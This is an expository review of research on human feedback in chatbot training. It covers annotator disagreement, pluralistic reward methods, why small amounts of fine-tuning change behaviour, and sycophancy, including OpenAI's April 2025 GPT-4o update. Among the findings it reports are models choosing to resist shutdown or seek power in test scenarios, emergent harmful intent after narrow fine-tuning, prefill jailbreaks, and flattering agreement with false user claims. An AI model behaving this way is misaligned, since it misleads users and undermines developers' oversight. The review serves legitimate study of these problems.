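Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models detect disagreement among annotators. For both MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every annotator's label, then tested them on 500 new pairs of responses. If a model detects disagreement, its scores for the two responses should be closer when annotators disagreed than when they agreed. The researchers measured how reliably this gap identified contested pairs, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.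 The models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and 0.48, and those trained on every label scored 0.44 and 0.49.

Keeping every vote did not help, although the 60/40 calculation suggests that it should. The calculation assumes that the reward model learns the vote share for each pair, but Zhang and colleagues tested the model on pairs it had never seen. Another of their models, trained on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, and still 1.34 points apart when they strongly disagreed.

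*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how the method of combining ratings affects the chatbots trained on them. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated 1,761 responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity, with about three raters per response. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven open models with DPO. GPT-4o-mini then scored the models' toxicity from 0 to 1.

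| Ratings used for training | Approximate number | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| The most common rating for each response | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But the version that kept every rating also had three times as many ratings, and the version that kept only unanimous ratings had very few, because raters disagreed on about 85% of responses. Ali and colleagues do not report a test with equal amounts of data.

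It is fairer to compare averaging with majority voting, since both give one label per response. Averaging did much better, probably because it uses all three ratings. When three people chose different points on the five-point scale, no rating was most common, so the researchers picked one of the three at random. This may explain why majority voting did little better than using the first rating. The experiment measured only whether the models became less toxic, so it does not show that they served people with minority views better.

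In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not, rather than choose the best one. Three participants judged the responses to each of 107 prompts, many of them on local topics such as religion and language. For 85 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two participants. A system that kept only the top response would discard the other acceptable ones.

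Chua and colleagues use the question of when Malaysia became independent as an example. Acceptable answers include 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Forcing annotators to choose one would make the other look wrong. A better response could give both dates and explain the difference.

The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that some of the discarded responses reflected a coherent point of view. For example, two of three participants accepted a response about using Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice.

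Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A reward model trained on comparisons scores every response and can give similar scores to two equally popular ones, so it would not simply discard the runner-up. The loss they describe would come mostly from using only winners as training data, or from optimising the chatbot with a weak KL penalty.

### Keeping the distribution of votes

One alternative is to train on soft labels, which record the share of votes for each option, such as 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that soft labels suit the model better because it already outputs probabilities and because vote shares estimate them more accurately than a single vote does.

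A reward model can also predict a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict both the average score for a response and how much people's scores would vary. This separates a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that some people love and others hate. The models predicted annotators' choices as accurately as standard ones did. At detecting contested pairs, they scored 0.62 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, which is above chance but still low.

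Siththaranjan and colleagues had already used such distributions for safety. They combined Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness without labeling which was which. They tested the resulting reward models on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The standard reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of cases. A model that predicted a distribution, and judged each response by a score near the bottom of it, did so in 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The researchers did not train a chatbot with these rewards.

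Soft labels on their own have had mixed results. *ResponseRank* (2025) used annotators' agreement rates as soft labels in the usual reward model loss and found only small, statistically insignificant effects. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) studied a different task, detecting sexism in Arabic comments. It found that methods that kept disagreement changed which comments the model and annotators agreed on more than they changed the overall level of agreement.

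Even a developer who knows for certain that 40% of users prefer response B to response A still has to decide whether the chatbot should give A, alternate between the two, or write something else. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that many voting rules also need more information than a single choice from each annotator.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training a separate reward model for each group of annotators. The groups don't have to be known in advance. The program assigns each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the reward models on their new groups, and repeats. It then trains the chatbot to maximise the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

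$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here *r_u* is the reward model for group *u*. To show why this might be necessary, Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a single reward model on two groups with different preferences. When the groups were the same size, it predicted the first group's choices 67% of the time and the second group's 70%. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted that group's choices 72% of the time and the smaller group's only 42%, which is worse than chance.

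They then trained chatbots from Tulu2-7B and counted how often each beat the original model by each group's standards. With MaxMin-RLHF, the win rates were 57.5% and 60.0%. A single reward model gave 56.0% and 52.0% when the groups were equal in size, and 55.1% and 45.1% when one was ten times as large. The MaxMin version seems to have used equal groups, so 56.0% and 52.0% are the fairer comparison. GPT-4 stood in for the annotators and judged the results on only 50 prompts, so the experiment is weak evidence about real groups, whose members disagree among themselves.

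The objective also ignores the size of each group. If one group wants A, another wants B, and both care equally, the objective leads the chatbot to give each response half the time, even if the second group contains only 1% of users. It also compares rewards between groups, but scores trained on comparisons have no natural zero point, so an arbitrary shift in one group's scores could change which group counts as worst off. *MPO* (2025) also objects that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that training several reward models is expensive.

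### Personalised rewards

A personalised reward model scores a response for a particular user. In the 60/40 example, it could give everyone the response they prefer, which no single ranking can do. Personalisation is most attractive for length, layout and level of detail, because annotators often disagree about these and they usually matter only to the reader. A developer can meet some of these preferences without a personalised reward model by letting users choose a style.

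The experiments above offer only indirect support. In Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation, the program sorted every user into the correct group after four rounds. But each simulated user followed one of two written preferences, whereas real people's choices depend more on the question. In *Hidden Consensus*, 19 of the 20 participants accepted different combinations of responses on different prompts.

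The main danger of personalisation is that a chatbot rewarded for pleasing one person may learn to confirm that person's beliefs. A chatbot can adjust the length of its answers to suit each user, but the dose it gives for a medicine should not depend on what the user hopes to hear. Personalisation also requires the developer to collect and store each user's preferences.

### A single standard and written rules

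Part of the case for a single standard is that some disagreement is error, and preserving it trains the chatbot on mistakes. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that estimates each annotator's reliability and gives less weight to unreliable ones. With ratings from the 227 annotators in MultiPref, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval was 41.1 with this method and 36.7 with ordinary DPO. But the method estimates reliability from the labels themselves, so it may also give less weight to people with unusual but consistent tastes.

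Developers have good reason not to serve some sincere preferences. If 40% of annotators prefer a response that insults an ethnic group or makes up a cure for cancer, the chatbot should not produce it 40% of the time or offer it to the users who would like it. This does not justify majority voting, because the majority may prefer the insult or the false cure.

Developers can instead write down what the chatbot should do in contested cases. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, had language models write a guideline for each pair of responses and label how controversial the pair was. Annotators then judged the pair under a protocol with separate instructions for each level of controversy, and checked facts with a search engine. The resulting reward models led seven benchmarks, and further tests suggested that the protocol helped. However, the benchmarks mostly reward agreement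 with a single correct label, so they cannot show whether the rules treated controversial cases fairly.

Written rules let people see and criticise the standard, but whoever writes the rules still decides what it is. Ali and colleagues object that principles fixed in advance can impose a narrow set of values.

A consistent rule can also lower a developer's scores in automatic evaluations. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model, that their reward model predicted would be most divisive. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always rated compliance higher. In six others, a chatbot asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and that response lost in five.

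## Why can a small amount of annotated data change behaviour so much?

LaMDA's annotated data was less than 0.001% as large as its pretraining data, yet the smallest LaMDA model trained on it beat the largest one trained without it on most measures. Researchers have three main explanations for effects like this. Fine-tuning may bring out abilities the base model already has, narrow the base model to one character among the many speakers it can imitate, or teach it something new. All three can be true of the same chatbot, but they lead to different predictions about what a few thousand examples can change.

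### Bringing out existing abilities

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning only teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the hypothesis and tested one of its consequences, that a small set of examples should be enough to teach that format.

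"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons or reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA. Of the demonstrations, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, 50 came from a collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the other 200. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. On 300 test prompts, crowdworkers found LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google Bard's 58% of the time, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset.

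These percentages count ties in LIMA's favour, so crowdworkers still preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. The figure of 1,000 examples also leaves out much of the human judgement behind them. A Stack Exchange answer could enter the set only if it was the top answer to its question and had a score of at least 10, so the site's readers had already rated it.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* by comparing base and tuned models token by token. They had a tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token.

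Across 1,000 questions, the base version of Llama 2 ranked the token chosen by the chat version first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The remaining tokens mostly reflected style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot". Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, were usually the base model's first choice too. The two models also agreed more as the answer went on.

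This method makes the models look more alike than they are, because the base model always continues from the tuned model's words. If someone asks how to break into a car, the tuned model begins with "Sorry", while the base model would have begun with a list of tools. After "Sorry", the base model may predict nearly every later token of the refusal, although it would never have refused by itself. A 200-token answer also contains about 16 tokens that the base model did not rank in its top three, so the two models' answers could diverge in many places.

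Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without changing any weights. Their method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens of text before the user's question: a short description of a good assistant and three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the results from 1 to 5. With this prompt, the untuned Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, higher than the 4.44 of its official tuned version. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters averaged 4.74, and its tuned version averaged 4.67. The smaller Llama 2 scored slightly lower than its tuned version.

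Later tests by Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, were less favourable. They used MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a model scores out of 10.

| Model | First turn, prompted base | First turn, tuned | Second turn, prompted base | Second turn, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
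| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The second-turn scores are low partly because URIAL's examples have only one turn. Adding a second turn to the examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but the tuned version of the model scored 7.73. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) cites evidence that examples in a prompt help larger models more reliably. Even so, GPT-4's base model with the prompt scored a full point below its tuned version on the first turn.

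Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. With no examples at all, the base version of Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 when it always chose the most probable token, with a penalty for repetition. Adding the URIAL prompt raised this only to 7.00. The base model's most probable continuation was often a reasonable answer, which supports the hypothesis. But the base model's text gets much worse when sampling is more random, while the tuned model does well at almost any setting.

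The content of the examples mattered as well as their style. With six good examples in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 on the first turn. When Zhao and colleagues paired each of the same six answers with the wrong question, the score fell to 2.13, close to the minimum of 1.

### How much of mathematics is style?

A test based on preferences, such as LIMA's evaluation, can reward a model for sounding like a chatbot even when its answers are wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) exposed this weakness using school mathematics in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems, and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from LIMA's evaluation, it preferred the LIMA copy's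 answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic kept improving up to the full set of 7,500. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification.

But improvement with more examples does not prove that the base model lacked the ability. It may have been able to solve the problems and needed many examples before it did so reliably. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, approach this by measuring how much information a model needs to reach a given score:

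$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

Here *T* is a task, δ is the target score, and θ is the model's weights. *P* is a program that can use the model. The model doesn't count towards the program's length, but everything else the program needs does, whether that is a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. If a very short program reaches a high score, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. Nobody can compute the shortest possible program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the shortest ones they could find.

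Most of the experiments used models that had completed only the main stage of pretraining. For Olmo 3, this stage left out chats and question-answer pairs, so Olmo 3 is a better test than models like Qwen2.5 that may have learned from such pairs. The base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A course in arithmetic would not fit into 545 bytes, so the model must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

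This measure counts only the finished program, so a developer may still need a lot of data to find a short one. It also doesn't rule out that fine-tuning teaches a model something new. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could at best get a score of 58.4% from SmolLM3, a smaller model, before its developers fine-tuned it, and 82.8% afterwards. The fine-tuning included training problems from the same benchmark and may have taught the model more mathematics. Alternatively, the researchers may have missed a program that would have done as well with the base model.

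*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses a narrower definition, counting a change as superficial only if adjusting the model's last layer can produce it. Such changes accounted for much of the improvement in safety and toxicity, but not for all the effects of fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that knowledge can be easy to bring out even when it isn't accessible from the last layer alone.

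### Choosing a character

A model that predicts web text has to continue the words of doctors, teenagers, fictional villains and customer-service bots. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's texts. Working out the speaker's persona makes the next words easier to predict, so pretraining rewards it.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, argues that fine-tuning selects one of these personas and refines it into a character called the Assistant. This goes further than the superficial alignment hypothesis because it predicts side effects. Training a model to do one thing should also make it do other things the same sort of character would do.

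In its strictest form, the account treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. For two possible characters, *A* and *B*, and examples with prompts *x* and responses *y*, the odds are

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{examples})}{P(B\mid\text{examples})}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\prod_i\frac{P(y_i\mid x_i,A)}{P(y_i\mid x_i,B)}$$

Suppose a base model gives a 1% chance that a patient expert will answer a question and a 99% chance that someone else will. If each demonstration is twice as likely to come from the expert as from someone else, the expert's probability rises to 56% after seven examples and 91% after ten. Because each example doubles the odds, a few consistent ones can determine which character answers, though they cannot supply facts that none of the characters know. Real training adjusts weights gradually and does not carry out this calculation, and Marks and colleagues think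 the strict form of this account is too strong.

Their best evidence is that narrow training can have broad effects. In one experiment they cite, a model fine-tuned to put security flaws into code also began to express a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the prompts in the training data asked for insecure code. The code was much the same, but writing it on request suggests an obedient programmer instead of a malicious one. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told that it was Pangolin, the model answered in German, although none of the training examples had shown it doing so.

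Studies of models' internal activity also support this explanation. Marks and colleagues describe a pattern of activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. The same pattern exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful professionals. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can detect emotion equally well from the activity of a base model and a tuned one. This is weaker support because it shows that the base model already had the material for an emotional character, but not how fine-tuning uses it.

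Behaviour unlike that of any person or character in the pretraining data would count against the account, as would goals that belong to the model and not to the Assistant. Marks and colleagues discuss several awkward cases. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a user's message that stopped just before the result of a coin toss. The task would be a probability problem if the coin landed heads and a script for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, its base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%.

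The coin belonged to the user, so the Assistant's preferences should not have affected how it landed. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into other text, though they also consider that the model itself may have acquired preferences. They explain other oddities, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, as the model failing to portray a competent character. This explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because it can attribute any unhuman behaviour to a poor portrayal.

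*Story Imprinting* (2026) is a more direct challenge. The experiment fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people, each written in response to a user's request. In 100 of them, a helpful person begins to give subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The tuned chatbot gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the figure for rude users was 0.9%.

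Writing a story about a spiteful adviser is no evidence that the writer is spiteful, so the persona account gives little reason to expect a chatbot to adopt the behaviour of characters it is trained to write. However, the chatbot adopted behaviour more often from characters who resembled it, such as helpful people, than from dismissive ones. The model therefore seems to represent the Assistant in much the same terms as human characters, as Marks and colleagues propose. But training on those characters can change the Assistant even when the training data contains none of the Assistant's own dialogue.

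### Text about AI in pretraining

If fine-tuning draws on characters from pretraining, stories about AI should affect the resulting chatbot. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behaved well or badly in high-stakes situations.

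They then gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, which served the AI's power or survival against its developers' wishes.

| Text about AI | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
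| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that ignored the content of the scenarios would score about 50%, because Tice and colleagues presented the answers in both orders. The 51% could therefore come from guessing, so the evidence that bad examples corrupt a model is weak. The good examples had a much clearer effect, including on scenarios the documents had not covered. Adding them only in the last tenth of training produced most of this effect.

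Part of this effect remained after fine-tuning on about two million conversations and 270,000 comparisons. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model trained on extra stories about bad AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early training on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove through fine-tuning.

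*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) shows how easily a little fine-tuning data can override such reading. The researchers continued the pretraining of GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships. In one version, the dispatchers followed a charter of rules, and in the other they maximised profit. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time.

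Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with decisions that broke the charter for profit, then repeated the fine-tuning. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the opposite experiment, the share of profitable choices fell from 92% to 46%.

The odds formula suggests why so few examples mattered, and why a dataset's size can be a poor guide to its effect. A decision that fits both motives is equally likely under either, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Only the 164 examples where the motives conflicted contained any evidence about motive, and all of them favoured the same one.

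In ordinary chat, however, the model that had learned to choose profit still endorsed the charter about as often as before, which a single consistent character does not explain. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, in which fine-tuning made a model behave safely in chats but not when it carried out tasks on its own.

### Learning something new

The ship experiment is also good evidence of new learning. The charter had seven rules, and Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of them in another set of fine-tuning examples. A model that had never read about the charter learned to follow all five. The rules were invented, so it could not have known them from pretraining, although it presumably already had a general ability to apply rules. It followed the two rules left out of the examples only 19% of the time, compared with 53% for a model that had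 read about those rules.

Evidence on facts is harder to interpret. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. A version fine-tuned to answer questions in several steps reached 32%, before any training on the events. Some of the answers must have been guessable or already in the pretraining data, so part of the improvement came from better use of what the model already knew. Raghavendra and colleagues report that this version was also better at using the new facts once it received them.

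Marks and colleagues cite studies with conflicting results on whether models can learn new abilities after pretraining. In one, small models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch. In another, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data. Reinforcement learning can create abilities without pretraining, since networks that started with random weights have reached superhuman play at chess and Go. But those networks learned from vast numbers of games, so their success is little evidence of what a few thousand annotated conversations can teach.

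Reinforcement learning often changes individual token choices only slightly. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics moved a model's probabilities less than imitation did. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that GRPO, a common algorithm, mostly reweights tokens that the base model already favoured. The paper's new method was more than ten times as likely as GRPO to move a token from a probability below 0.1% to first place. The paper calls this new behaviour, but an improbable token may just be an unusual choice of words.

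Small changes can also amount to a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time, so that it solves the whole problem in about 0.5% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 61% of the time. A user could have found a correct solution among a few hundred of the base model's attempts, so one could say training only brought out an existing ability. But with 500 steps, the base model would practically never succeed, while a model with 99.9% accuracy per step would succeed 61% of the time, so on long tasks there is little practical difference between improving an old ability and gaining a new one.

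### Why counting examples understates the training

LIMA's 1,000 examples contain about 760,000 tokens, 90% of them in the answers. Zhou and colleagues trained on the examples for 15 passes, with 32 examples in each update, for a total of about 470 updates, although they kept a version from between the fifth and tenth passes. Nearly all of these updates pushed the model towards the same style, whereas web text pushes a model towards many different ones. Repeating the examples adds no information, but it strengthens the effect of the information they contain.

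Masking also concentrates the training on the assistant's answers. These often follow special tokens that the base model has never seen, so pretraining has done little to determine what comes after them. Fine-tuning therefore has less learned behaviour to override than the trillions of web tokens used in pretraining suggest. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat markers, it continued with the code of a notebook file, much as a base model might.

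With RLHF, the number of human judgements is an even worse measure of the amount of training. InstructGPT's reward model scored answers to prompts that nobody had labelled, and such a model can score as many answers as the developer generates, including answers with kinds of mistakes that no annotator saw. Its scores all depend on the original rankings, so the chatbot can also learn the same error from the reward model thousands of times.

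### Format, tone, refusal and role

The explanations fit some behaviours better than others.

| Behaviour | Best explanation | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Format, such as answering and then stopping | Bringing out what the base model can do | Prompted base models fall behind in later turns |
| Tone | Bringing out a familiar style, or choosing a character who has it | Tuned models keep their quality under random sampling, and base models do not |
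| Refusal | Choosing a cautious character, with some new learning | Tuned models also refuse where no Assistant is speaking |
| Role, such as speaking as an AI assistant | Choosing a character | A model can profess one motive and act on another |
| Skills and facts | Bringing out common skills; new learning for invented rules | Nobody can cleanly separate the two on long tasks |

The evidence is most mixed for refusal. Only 13 of LIMA's training examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request, yet the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts. This fits the idea that the base model had already learned how a responsible person would reply. But LIMA responded safely to only 6 of the 10 malicious requests, and did worse when the malicious intent was implicit.

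Refusals also depend heavily on their first few words. Marks and colleagues note that people can often get a harmful answer by starting the model's response with something like "Sure, I'm happy to help", because the model then continues in the same spirit. In other situations, tuning changes more than the opening of a response. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject when given the start of a document on making anthrax, with no user or assistant in it. Researchers have also found that a small share of internal features, under 1% in one study, exist only in tuned models, and some of these relate to refusal.

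## Which chatbot habits can be traced to annotators' judgements?

A chatbot that praises every business plan, or answers a simple question with a page of bullet points, may have learned the habit from annotators' judgements, web text, demonstrations or another model's ratings. Tracing it to annotators' judgements requires evidence that annotators favour the habit in otherwise similar responses, that the reward model learned to score it higher, and that the chatbot shows more of it after training on those scores. Most habits have good evidence for only one or two of these.

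### Effects that developers wanted

DeepMind's Sparrow nearly meets this standard for safety. DeepMind trained a classifier on annotators' judgements of which conversations broke the rules, and reinforcement learning then made the chatbot break them less often. Training it to imitate approved replies also reduced rule-breaking.

InstructGPT became better at following instructions after training on its contractors' written answers, and improved again after training on their rankings of model outputs.

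The reduction in toxic replies is harder to attribute to annotators' comparisons. BlenderBot became less toxic by imitating polite crowdworkers, without any comparisons. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language, so the difference may just be another case of following instructions.

### Do annotators favour agreement?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user rather than what is accurate or warranted. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. Assistants that could identify a poem as John Donne's often analysed it as Sylvia Plath's if the user said it was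 hers.

To look for a cause, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and had GPT-4 label how the two responses differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworkers' choices from these features. The model was right 71.3% of the time on new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. With everything else equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was always among the strongest features, though not always the strongest. Crowdworkers also favoured truthful responses.

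This analysis does not separate agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that distinction in three sets of human comparisons. They had a model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each response agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often annotators preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

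| Source of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Users of Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three sets, the most common result was that the two responses agreed with the user equally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. However, the Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims is large, and those voters were real users judging responses to their own messages. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites similar research on users, who rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again.

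Even if annotators reward agreement only when the user's claim is valid, a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general. This can happen when most users' claims in the dataset are valid, because favouring agreement is easier to learn than checking each claim.

### From the reward model to the chatbot

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic response, which persuasively endorsed the misconception, above a brief correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic responses, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 candidates using a similar reward model, while the brief corrections gave no explanation. The sycophantic response usually scored lower than a correction that explained the error, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without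 access to fact-checking tools also chose the truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what such scores do to a chatbot. Let *p* be the starting model's probability of agreeing with a false claim. At the optimum of RLHF, that probability changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*r*/β) over responses that agree, *m*₀ is the same average over responses that correct the user, and *Z* is the average over all responses. As before, *r* is the reward and β the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose every agreeing response scores 0.1, every correction scores 0, and β is 0.1. A model that agreed 20% of the time would then agree 40% of the time. One that agreed only 1% of the time would rise to just 2.7%, so a model that is already sure of its facts has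 little sycophancy to amplify.

The exponential gives great weight to rare high scores. If 99% of agreeing responses score −0.5 and 1% score 1, agreement scores much lower than correction on average. But with β still at 0.1, *m*₁ is about 220 and *m*₀ is 1, so training would make the model more sycophantic.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version trained only on demonstrations.

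These results may explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly gave biased feedback on users' work and repeated their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 responses from another model, repetition of mistakes decreased. A reward model that scores correction higher on most questions, but agreement higher on a large minority, can increase or decrease agreement with users, depending on the prompts and the starting model.

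There is therefore some evidence at every stage linking annotators' judgements to sycophancy, but no experiment has followed one set of human comparisons through to a more sycophantic chatbot. The closest case is Claude 2, whose reward model learned partly from the kind of comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analysed, but also from AI judgements of harmlessness. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or demonstrations must have contributed.

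### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind involved feedback from ordinary users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

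OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not allow for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes meant, among other things, to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of these changes was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

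Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that the feedback from users probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable responses. In some cases it saw ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

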